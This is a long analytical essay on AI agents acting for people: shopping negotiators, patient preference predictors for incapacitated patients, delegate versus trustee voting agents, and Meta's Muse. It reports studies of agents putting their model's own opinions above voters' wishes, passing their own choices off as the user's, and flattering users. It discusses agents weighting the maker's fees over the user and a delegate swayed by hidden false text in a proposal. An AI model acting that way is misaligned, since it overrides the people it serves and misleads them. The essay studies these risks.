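If missing information was the main problem, a longer interview seems likely to help, though the digital twins give some reason for doubt. More than 500 answers per person produced only a weak correlation, but many of those answers probably had little to do with what the twins had to predict. Five minutes about books may help an agent choose a book more than several hours about politics would.

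Direct questions would be even more efficient. An agent can find a person's complete ranking of ten books by asking at most 22 well-chosen questions of the form "Would you rather read this one or that one?" At five seconds each, they take less than two minutes. The ranking would be exact, but it would cover only those ten books, and an agent in a market can't know in advance everything it will be offered. A chat about taste is less exact, but it can guide the agent on books that nobody has mentioned.

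The agent then has to fill in whatever the chat left out. *Twin-2K-500* describes a related problem that Gui and Toubia identified in 2023. Researchers who simulate an experiment with a language model have difficulty specifying everything the model should hold fixed. For example, a model that is told a product costs more might also infer that the product is better, so its simulated customers would respond to more than the price. An agent that is told "I loved a space opera" may similarly infer that the reader wants another.

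One remedy is for the agent to ask its user when an offer arrives. If it had asked "Would you give up the comic novel for the space opera?" before the second swap, the invented reader would have kept their favourite book. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms, partly about when an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation. Because the user's attention is limited, it makes sense to interrupt only when the answer could change the decision and a mistake would be serious, which is more often true of a lease than of a paperback.

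Anthropic's researchers also suggest testing agents before people rely on them. As Realtid reports, they point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents might need a similar certification, and a test of whether they have understood their client. An agent could earn the certification once for all its users, but it would have to take the second test for each person, because an agent that understands one client well may misread the next.

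Such a test would also have to be fairly demanding. Ten books make 45 pairs, and an agent would need to get at least 33 of them right for its principal to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. The average agent in Project Swap got about 27 right.

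## Speaking for patients who cannot speak

A test like that needs a client who can answer questions. An unconscious patient can't answer them, object to her advocate's decisions, or choose a different advocate. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a patient, a married 26-year-old woman called S. Her heart stopped, and the lack of oxygen badly damaged her brain. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

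### Two standards for deciding

A surrogate makes decisions for a patient who cannot decide for herself. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate acts as a delegate and makes the choice the patient would make if she could. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate acts as a trustee and chooses whatever is best for the patient overall.

The standards apply in different circumstances. According to the Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), a living will comes first. Without one, relatives or legal representatives use substituted judgement, working out what the patient would presumably want. Doctors turn to best interests when an emergency leaves no time for that, or when nobody knows enough about the patient. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people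 never write a living will, and that those who do often fail to cover the situation they end up in.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the answer should settle her treatment. Better predictions can help only with the factual question.

### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

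*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. In each, researchers described medical situations to people who could still decide for themselves and asked which treatments they would want. A surrogate for each person separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates got 68% of 19,526 predictions right. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

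*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same researchers, quotes a scenario in which a stroke leaves someone in a coma and on a breathing machine. After a few months, recovery looks unlikely. Should doctors try to revive the person if their heart stops?

As with digital twins, a high score means little when most people give the same answer. *Informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) tested 200 pairs. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96% of surrogates predicted correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

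$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how many people on each side said yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In another of the study's scenarios, kappa was slightly below zero.

The evidence on whether talking helps is more mixed than the 68% review suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) covers studies in which surrogate accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In Matheis-Kraft's 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher were more accurate than those who hadn't. Whether a conversation helps may depend on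 what people talk about.

Some surrogates don't try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, in effect using the best-interests standard. Others try to follow the patient's wishes but can't entirely put aside their own, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found.

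### What the hypothetical scenarios leave out

Nobody can find out what an unconscious patient wants now, so the scenarios compare a surrogate's prediction with a conscious person's guess about what they would want in a condition they have probably never been in. The scenarios also test surrogates in calm settings. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that real surrogates do worse, because they have to absorb complicated medical facts while stressed and grieving.

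People's own answers are also inconsistent. In *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, Kim (2014) puts the reliability of preferences about future medical decisions at 60% to 80% and argues that researchers can't validate any predictor beyond that limit.

The true ceiling may be a little higher. Suppose a woman has a settled view but sometimes gives the other answer at random. If she repeats 80% of her yes-or-no answers, each answer matches her settled view about 89% of the time, because $0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.80$, so a predictor that knew her settled view would match about 89% of her answers. If she repeats only 60%, the ceiling is about 72%. Relatives who score 68% could therefore be about 21 points below the ceiling or only about 4.

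### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested whether a crude rule could predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates do. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Surrogates did better than their usual 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The comparison is approximate because the researchers had to decide how to apply the rule to vague prognoses such as "unlikely". Still, knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage over a rule that used no information about the individual.

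Rid and Wendler developed this idea into the Patient Preference Predictor in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014). Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and record traits such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate which treatment a patient with particular traits would most likely choose. Hospitals could show the estimate to relatives, use it in place of relatives, or let people choose in advance between a relative and the predictor.

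The designers would still have to make choices that the data don't settle. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions on Behalf of Unrepresented Patients?*, Sharadin (2019) points out that they must decide which traits to include and how to weigh them, and that several models may be equally reasonable. If one model estimates a 60% chance that S would want tube feeding and another estimates 40%, her treatment could depend on which model the hospital bought.

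### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, the P4. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on a small collection of one person's text, which could include her emails, health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors and answers to questions about treatment. They could give the medical material more weight by repeating it more often in training. Ideally, the P4 would predict which treatment she would choose, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision. Most young women in S's condition might refuse tube feeding, while S's own writing suggests that she would want it.

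Nobody had completed and formally tested such a model by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The closest is a system that Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built from survey data on 1,811 Swiss adults and described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information that health records are likely to contain, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation more accurately than that person's partner did, and the most accurate was right 70.6% of the time.

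The system's advantage over partners on the same question is firmer evidence than its 70.6% accuracy, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often always answering "yes" would have been right. At that accuracy, about three patients in ten get the wrong prediction. This also isn't a test of the P4's central idea, because the system learned from survey answers rather than a patient's own writing.

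Earp and colleagues are more encouraged by the digital twins that reached 85% on a social survey, and say that similar accuracy in predicting patients' preferences would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the 85% is a relative accuracy, unlike the surrogates' 68%, so surrogates might score just as well on the same measure. They also cite a study by Nolan and colleagues in which language models produced medically reasonable recommendations from simulated notes and value profiles, though a patient could still have refused a medically reasonable recommendation.

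Hospital records are imperfect training data because they show what doctors ordered, which can differ from what patients wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. Researchers planning a resuscitation predictor asked on a BMJ blog whether it should predict the order a patient had or the one the patient would have wanted.

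### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Sharadin (2018) argues in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* that even a correct prediction about S leaves a problem that also arises in law. If 90 of 100 spectators entered a stadium without paying, a court would hesitate to hold any one spectator liable on that figure alone, even though he is 90% likely not to have paid. Similarly, a doctor can infer from the choices of other young women what S probably wanted, but learns nothing from them about her in particular.

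Some critics add that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. If a grandson knows that his grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma, doctors can respect that wish even if the grandson has no idea why. This is a good reply to the demand for understanding, but it doesn't answer the point about statistics, because the predictor, unlike the grandson, relies on evidence from strangers rather than from the patient.

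The P4 is meant to close that gap by using the patient's own words. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that nobody needs a P4 where good personal evidence exists, and that the model relies on population patterns where it doesn't. The first half of this objection overlooks evidence that exists but that nobody remembers. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in his friend's father's condition. His family would be glad to have that email, but they could then read it themselves, so much of the benefit comes from the search and not from the prediction. A family can also check whether an email exists much more easily than they can check a model's claim about what a person valued.

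Another critic, Schwan, asked whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits their values. Earp and colleagues chose the second. They wouldn't withhold intravenous drugs from a patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse. This is sensible, but it makes the P4 harder to test. In the scenarios, people say what they would choose, so a prediction that correctly discounted the man's fear would count as wrong.

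Even a perfect prediction wouldn't make the model S's representative, because she never chose it and it can't be held responsible for the decision. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, writes that such systems can estimate likelihoods but can't bear moral responsibility, and wants every recommendation to pass through clinicians and ethics oversight. Earp and colleagues also want people to remain responsible. The lack of choice is easier to fix, since someone could name a predictor in a living will. But S has no living will, and neither do most of the patients who need a predictor the most.

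### Wishes that have gone out of date

Ahmad calls treating a patient's old values as current ones the "frozen self" error. People often want aggressive treatment early in an illness and comfort later. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stay stable, but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could include text from a patient's last few weeks, whereas a living will may be many years old, though this helps only if the patient was still writing during those weeks.

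Newer data can't help when the illness changes what the patient wants. A hypothetical retired teacher always said she would refuse antibiotics if she had severe dementia. She now has it, develops pneumonia, and spends her days contentedly listening to music. Doctors following substituted judgement would let the infection run its course, while those following best interests would treat her. Even a perfect prediction of what she used to want wouldn't settle which standard they should follow. Earp and colleagues accept that doctors should ask about a patient's present attitudes where she can express any, and that these may deserve weight in their own right. This conflict doesn't arise for S, who can express none, so the only worry is that the evidence is old.

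### Whether patients want a machine to decide

Patients may care about who decides as well as what is decided. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients wanted a surrogate to decide for them. The plausible range was wide, from 17% to 90%, mainly because one study found only 2%. Without that study, the estimate was 71%.

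Some of this support may rest on a belief that relatives know what the patient wants. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know this. That minority is too large to ignore, and patients who want an accurate decision may not want a machine to make it. In 2024 Earp and colleagues knew of no evidence on whether patients would prefer a P4 to their family. Some would want one to spare their relatives the burden of deciding.

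*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) found that surrogates thought predictors were a good idea but wanted to decide how to use them. That may be hard in practice, because if S's parents see a prediction that she had an 80% chance of refusing the feeding, they may feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to see the prediction, and that a disagreement with it might reveal that a relative is arguing from their own needs.

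The case for a predictor is strongest when a patient has no relatives or friends to ask. Otherwise, a doctor who has never met the patient has to judge what they would want, and several studies have found that doctors predict patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates do.

### Patients whose groups have little data

A predictor can be accurate on average and still fail some groups badly. In one American survey that Shalowitz and colleagues used for their simple rule, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts refusal is wrong about the remaining quarter. If that quarter includes most members of a small religious community, the rule is wrong about most of the community, but these errors barely lower its average accuracy because the community is small.

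More data would help, but Ahmad warns that medical records often contain little about what marginalised patients want. He also notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both mistrust of hospitals and cultural differences. A model that learned from these orders would treat the effects of mistrust as a preference. Requiring it to recommend these orders at the same rate for every group would remove that error but also erase real differences in what people want. Ahmad makes this argument himself, so it's odd that he also lists a gap of less than 5% between groups' outcomes as a possible audit measure. A better audit would compare the predictions for each group with its members' stated wishes.

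A personalised model would depend less on group data, but it would favour people who had left a long written record. Language models may also be worst at imitating the patients who most need this help. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (2026) found simulated patients least reliable for subgroups whose members differed most from one another, though it measured understanding of medical documents, not treatment preferences.

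Human surrogates may serve some groups badly too. The 2019 study of life-story narratives cites research on African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of patients and surrogates agreed about the goals of end-of-life care. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 68% for specific treatments, but it means a predictor that works better for some groups than for others could still improve on human surrogates for the group it serves worst.

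Ahmad also argues that the two kinds of error aren't equally bad. A wrong do-not-resuscitate order can end a life the patient wanted to keep, while doctors and family can still review a decision to treat. Suppose wrongly withholding resuscitation is $k$ times as bad as wrongly attempting it, and $p$ is the probability that the patient would refuse it. Recommending the order then does less expected harm only if $(1-p)k < p$, or

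$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The threshold is 50% if the errors are equally bad and 90% if wrongly withholding is nine times as bad. Patients would disagree about $k$. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube to live as equal to or worse than death. A hospital that used a 90% threshold for everyone would protect patients whose wishes the model had misread, but it would also resuscitate some who would have refused.

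## Voting as people would, or as would be best for them

Doctors turn to a patient's best interests mainly when they can't work out what she would have chosen. An agent that votes on behalf of a healthy adult could follow either standard on every ballot. Fulay and colleagues tested how much the choice of standard matters by having language models vote on behalf of the same people under each one.

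### How the models voted

GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans of varied ages, incomes and parties. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, and the smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku) then voted on 15 policies on behalf of each person. Ten policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, and five were on topics where experts largely agree, such as fluoride in drinking water. Each policy also had a reversed version, such as removing the fluoride, to catch votes that depended on wording. The researchers separately asked each model whether it would support each policy, with no voter in mind, and they call this answer the model's default.

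As a delegate, a model read a biography and predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how well the person would do if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote. In one method, the model gave a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome:

$$U(\alpha) = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the short term. Suppose a commuter would score 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term if a new transport tax passed, and 60 and 50 if it failed. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a yes vote scores 44 and a no vote scores 59, so the trustee votes no. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a yes vote scores 76 and a no vote scores 51, so it votes yes. The trustee's vote changes at $\alpha = 0.6$, where both options score 56.

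In the other method, the model scored six consecutive five-year periods:

$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^{t} u_t$$

Here $\alpha$ works the other way round. When it is 1, all thirty years count equally, and when it is 0.1, each five-year period counts a tenth as much as the one before. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 therefore makes the trustee short-sighted in this method but far-sighted in the other. Fulay and colleagues average both methods along a single scale and don't say whether they reversed one of them first. They probably did, since they consistently describe the results below as long-term. If they didn't, those results mix far-sighted votes with short-sighted ones.

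The two roles differ in more than time horizon. One of the fictional voters, Margaret, is a staunch Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored having the pension 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 for not having it. Yes wins at every value of $\alpha$, so her vote changed because the trustee considered only how the policy would benefit her, not because it thought further ahead. Many people vote for what they think is right even when it costs them money, and a trustee like this treats their principles as mistakes.

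### Towards the model's own opinions

On contested policies, the long-term trustees agreed with the model's default much more often than the delegates did.

| Votes that match the model's default on contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
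| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration, which all four models favour by default, rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees.

Some of this drift could come from a tendency to find something good in any proposal, which the reversed wordings help test. In the published figures, averaged by wording, GPT-4o mini's trustee matched its default on 94% of votes with the original wordings, where the default was nearly always yes, but on only 51% with the reversed ones. Its apparent drift is therefore mostly a tendency to vote yes. It cast 97% of its votes for banning genetically modified food and 100% for allowing it. Claude Sonnet's trustee matched its default on 74% of votes with the original wordings and 70% with the reversed ones, both well above its delegate's rates,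 so a tendency to agree doesn't fully explain its drift.

On topics where experts agree, trustees generally moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet's agreement with the experts rose by 17 points and Claude Haiku's by 4, while GPT-4o mini's fell slightly.

This may not count in the trustee's favour, because the models' default views on these topics almost always matched the experts'. The good result and the bad one may both occur because a trustee moves towards its model's default view. To test whether trustees follow expertise, researchers would need topics where that default is wrong.

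### Whose votes changed

The sample had 36 Republicans, 25 independents and 39 Democrats. With each group weighted by its size, moving from delegate to trustee raised agreement with the models' defaults by about 14 points. Republicans contributed 15.5 points and independents less than one, while Democrats slightly reduced the total.

This is unfair even though everyone has the same agent. A Democrat's trustee mostly votes as she would have voted, while a Republican's often votes for the other side. Republicans would still have 36 votes out of 100, but many would be cast against their own views. The loss would be hard to notice because everybody would still have a vote. Fulay and colleagues also warn that widespread use of trustees could concentrate power in the companies that make the models. If most people rely on the same few models, the models' errors won't cancel out.

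The shift among poorer voters is harder to judge. A universal pension may well be worth more to someone with little money, so even a trustee that worked perfectly might change more of their votes. But this doesn't explain the results on immigration, or on eating less meat to protect the environment, where support rose from 65% to about 95%. Most voters have much less to gain personally from those policies.

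Expert consensus is also an imperfect measure of a person's interests. Economists favour free trade because it benefits a country as a whole, but a steelworker may lose his job to imports. A trustee that voted for tariffs on his behalf could be serving him well, but the experiment would count its vote as a departure from the experts. Nobody can check the trustees' scores against the voters' later lives either, because the voters, including Margaret, are fictional.

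### Newer models and real voters

Nobody appears to have repeated the trustee half of the experiment with models released in 2026. The closest test, in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026), covers only delegates. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an older open model to predict how real Americans voted in three presidential elections, based on each voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics.

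For the 5,141 voters in the 2020 sample, Claude predicted about 85% of votes correctly, and the overall Democratic share it predicted was 3 points off. But it put men's Democratic share 10.6 points too low and women's 3.5 points too high, which made the gap between them about three times its real size. It also exaggerated the gap between voters with more and less education. Asking five times didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made matters worse, raising the largest error for any racial group, the 89 Native American voters, from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

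If delegates exaggerate differences between groups, the fictional Republicans who agreed with the models only 19% of the time may have been caricatures, and a trustee might change fewer of a real Republican's votes. Better information about each person could make delegates more accurate. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained models on Brazilians' choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in 2022. The models predicted people's other choices more accurately than a rule that assumed they always backed their own side's proposals.

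Which way a trustee drifts may also depend on the model and the ballot. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and had them vote on real referendums. The models were left of centre on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed most with centrist parties. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A trustee built on either of these models might oppose almost any change. The policies Fulay and colleagues used are closer to questionnaire items than to referendum texts, so the leftward drift they found may not carry over to real ballots.

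Some developers seem to have trained their models to avoid taking sides. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 Swedish political issues, and OpenAI's model usually wrote neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of them. Neutrality helps with essays, but a trustee still has to vote yes or no.

*Generative AI voting* (2026) is more optimistic and concludes that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to models' biases and inconsistencies. Qi and colleagues accept that combining many votes cancels random errors, but point out that it can't remove errors that push a whole group the same way. A trustee's drift towards its model's opinions is one such error.

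### Paternalism and flattery

A trustee is prone to paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper about training models to follow a written specification, includes a rule against it. The model should explain any risks and then respect the person's choice, because users live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives. That reason is weaker for voting, because a vote also affects the voter's neighbours.

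Another reason to let people's own opinions decide is that an election is supposed to show what citizens think. The losers can accept the result because more people disagreed with them. If trustees cast the votes, the result reflects a few models' predictions of what is good for people, and the losers have much less reason to accept it. Experts who think voters are wrong about fluoride can still try to persuade them.

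The opposite failure is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) explains that developers train models on users' immediate satisfaction, which can reward appeasement over accurate advice. Fulay and colleagues see a similar problem in delegates, which put what a person wants now ahead of what would serve them later. But a delegate can follow its principal's wishes without flattering her. It can tell her that the evidence supports fluoride and still vote against fluoride, as she wants. It would be flattering her if it hid the evidence to keep her approval.

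A more serious problem for delegates is that people often have no opinion to copy. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist recalls a Californian ballot with ten statewide propositions, followed by judges, school boards and water districts. A delegate with no evidence about its principal's view on water districts should ask her or abstain. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to recognise when a user's stated preferences don't settle a decision, so an agent may make its own choice and present it as the user's. Such a delegate would drift towards its model's opinions much as a trustee does, even though its principal never asked for one. Debate can make the drift worse. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which agents with assigned political positions moved towards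 the model's own views as they argued.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to promote long-term well-being, proposes letting users pick a mode that sets how much their AI pushes back, see brief reasons for any pushback and override it. This protects people fairly well from paternalism but less well from flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that offering people neutral, challenging and sycophantic systems didn't reduce their preference for the sycophantic one.

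### Advising before voting

An agent could also advise its principal and leave the decision to her. Many people seem to want this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults and found a preference for letting AI do much of the work while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, participants minded unauthorised actions more than wrong answers and wanted to confirm anything irreversible, which would include casting a vote.

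Suppose the agent votes as a delegate but consults its principal whenever its trustee estimate differs. In the experiment, Republicans' agreement with the models' defaults rose by 43 points, so the two roles must have led to different choices on at least 43% of their contested votes. For Democrats the minimum is 6%. A Republican's agent would therefore probably consult her far more often than a Democrat's would.

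Those objections could also change her mind. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions can influence the opinions people express even when they keep final approval. The advice may also be skewed. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model advising German voters recommended the far-right AfD much more often than an expert-based model did, and almost never recommended the left-wing party Die Linke. Such advice could shift people's opinions toward the model's bias, while their votes still appeared to be their own.

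The agent could reduce this risk by challenging only factual beliefs. If a voter opposes fluoride because she thinks it does nothing for teeth, the agent should show her the evidence, but it should vote as she asks if her objection is that she doesn't want the government to medicate her. Many disagreements mix facts with values, though, and somebody still has to decide which facts are settled.

An AI advocate could also predict how the person it represents would vote after hearing the arguments. This would respect her values while correcting her mistakes, but current models may not be able to do it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll, in which citizens discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. The simulated people's answers were often much more alike than real people's, and support for the proposals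 came from different demographic groups than in the real poll.

The economists Hans Gersbach and César Martinelli would use predicted votes to start a debate. As Swissinfo describes their proposal, each citizen's digital twin would vote in the first round of a referendum. The result would be public but not binding, and people would discuss it before the second round. Voters would still make the final decision, though a skewed first round could influence them.

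An agent also needs a way to detect when its recommendation is unreliable. The political scientist who built a delegate on Claude Opus 4.5 found that it voted as its principal would have on a shareholder proposal to Microsoft, but switched sides when the proposal contained hidden text with false claims about who supported it. One suggested remedy is to warn users when small changes in wording would reverse the recommendation. An agent could do this by considering every proposal in both its original and reversed forms, and asking its principal whenever its answers conflict. This test would have made GPT-4o mini ask about genetically modified food, but it would often miss Claude Sonnet's drift, which was more consistent.

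## Loyalty to the user, the maker and the other side

When GPT-4o voted against Margaret's wishes, its maker had nothing obvious to gain. But the company behind a shopping agent may profit from what the agent buys. The most popular example is Muse, a free personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Within six weeks, more than 10 million people there and in Canada had set one up.

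### Whom Muse serves and who pays for it

Meta (2026) presents Muse as an agent that works towards its user's goals and can "negotiate on their behalf", for instance to lower a bill or sell a car for more. Muse asks for approval before it buys anything and keeps a record of what it has done. The announcement covers privacy and security in detail, but not what happens when the user's interests differ from Meta's.

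*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that Muse launched without advertising and that heavy users could pay $20 or $100 a month. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the average purchase is over $200, and that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which make several hundred dollars a year from each American. With a hypothetical 5% fee, Meta would need thirty $200 purchases per user to earn $300 a year from fees alone.

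A fee like this could affect what the agent recommends. Suppose an agent ranks offers by

$$\text{score} = v - p + \lambda f$$

Here $v$ is what the item is worth to the user, $p$ is its price, $f$ is the fee the maker would earn, and $\lambda$ is the weight the agent gives to that fee. For a loyal agent, $\lambda$ is zero. If a suitcase costs $200 at a shop that pays no fee and $206 at a shop that pays 5%, or $10.30, the agent picks the more expensive shop once $\lambda$ is above about 0.58. If only the more expensive shop has the suitcase, and it is worth $200 to the user, an agent with the same $\lambda$ buys it even though she would be better off without it.

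There is no evidence that Muse gives fees any weight, but a user would struggle to tell if it did. In *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), Reuters describes asking Muse for athletic shoes. Muse set a $60 limit and suggested only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas after the testers told it to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. This was probably an ordinary mistake, but a paid preference would have looked the same. Having Muse ask for the user's approval doesn't solve the problem, since a user who sees one reasonable offer has little reason to refuse it.

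Advertising is a second source of conflict. Fortune (2025) reported that advertising made up 98% of Meta's revenue, and that Meta would start using conversations with its older chatbot to personalise advertisements. Meta promises not to share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, but it told Engadget that activity such as shopping could "indirectly" influence the advertisements people see (*Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*). The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) points out that Meta could revoke this promise, at least until it releases a planned version that encrypts each user's data so that Meta can't read it. Even encryption wouldn't remove the conflict over fees, because Meta doesn't need to read the user's messages to get paid when she buys a suitcase.

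### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, warned of products like this a year before Muse. They describe intermediaries along three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- Whether the intermediary represents one party, as a lawyer does, or goes back and forth between the parties, as a matchmaker does.
- Whether it advances its principal's interests or somebody else's, and how much value it takes from the deal for itself.
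- How far it determines what the parties can do. A telephone line determines very little, while eBay determines a lot when it stops buyers and sellers from swapping contact details.

They argue that today's platforms go between users and businesses, serve themselves and determine a great deal. Meta presents Muse as a representative of its user, but its fees make it doubtful that Muse serves the user rather than Meta. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is developing a standard with Shopify and Walmart for how consumers' agents deal with businesses' agents. If the standard catches on, Meta will also determine a great deal, because it will have helped decide what every shopper's agent can ask for.

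Kapoor and colleagues use the term "platform agent" for an agent that a platform company controls and designs in its own interests. Their alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user. This term is narrower than "AI advocate", which covers an AI that acts for one person but may be disloyal. Real products fall between platform agents and agent advocates.

They expect platform agents to be worse than today's platforms because users will depend on them more. A targeted advertisement rarely changes what any one person does, but an agent that has read someone's messages for years knows that person as a close friend would, and could use that knowledge to manipulate them. Shoppers can still compare prices elsewhere, and Airbnb guests can book a second stay directly with the host, but people who delegate these tasks to an agent will check less themselves. Leaving will also be harder,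 because a new agent would have to learn everything about the user again.

They propose three remedies. Governments should fund computing power and capable AI models that no platform owns, because a small company that builds on a rival's model depends on that rival's goodwill. Developers and standards bodies should agree on open standards so agents from different makers can deal with each other safely. These would include credentials showing who is accountable for an agent, and clearing houses that watch for fraud and collusion. Competition regulators should stop platforms from shutting out independent agents.

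Amazon's dispute with Muse shows why the last remedy is harder than it sounds. According to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*, Amazon blocked Muse in September, arguing that agents should respect a retailer's decision about whether to take part. Walmart let Muse in through a gateway Walmart controls. Forcing retailers to admit every agent would help a small independent advocate, but it would also help Muse, which already has millions of users. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that credentials could certify an agent's duty to its user. A regulator could then make access depend on having one.

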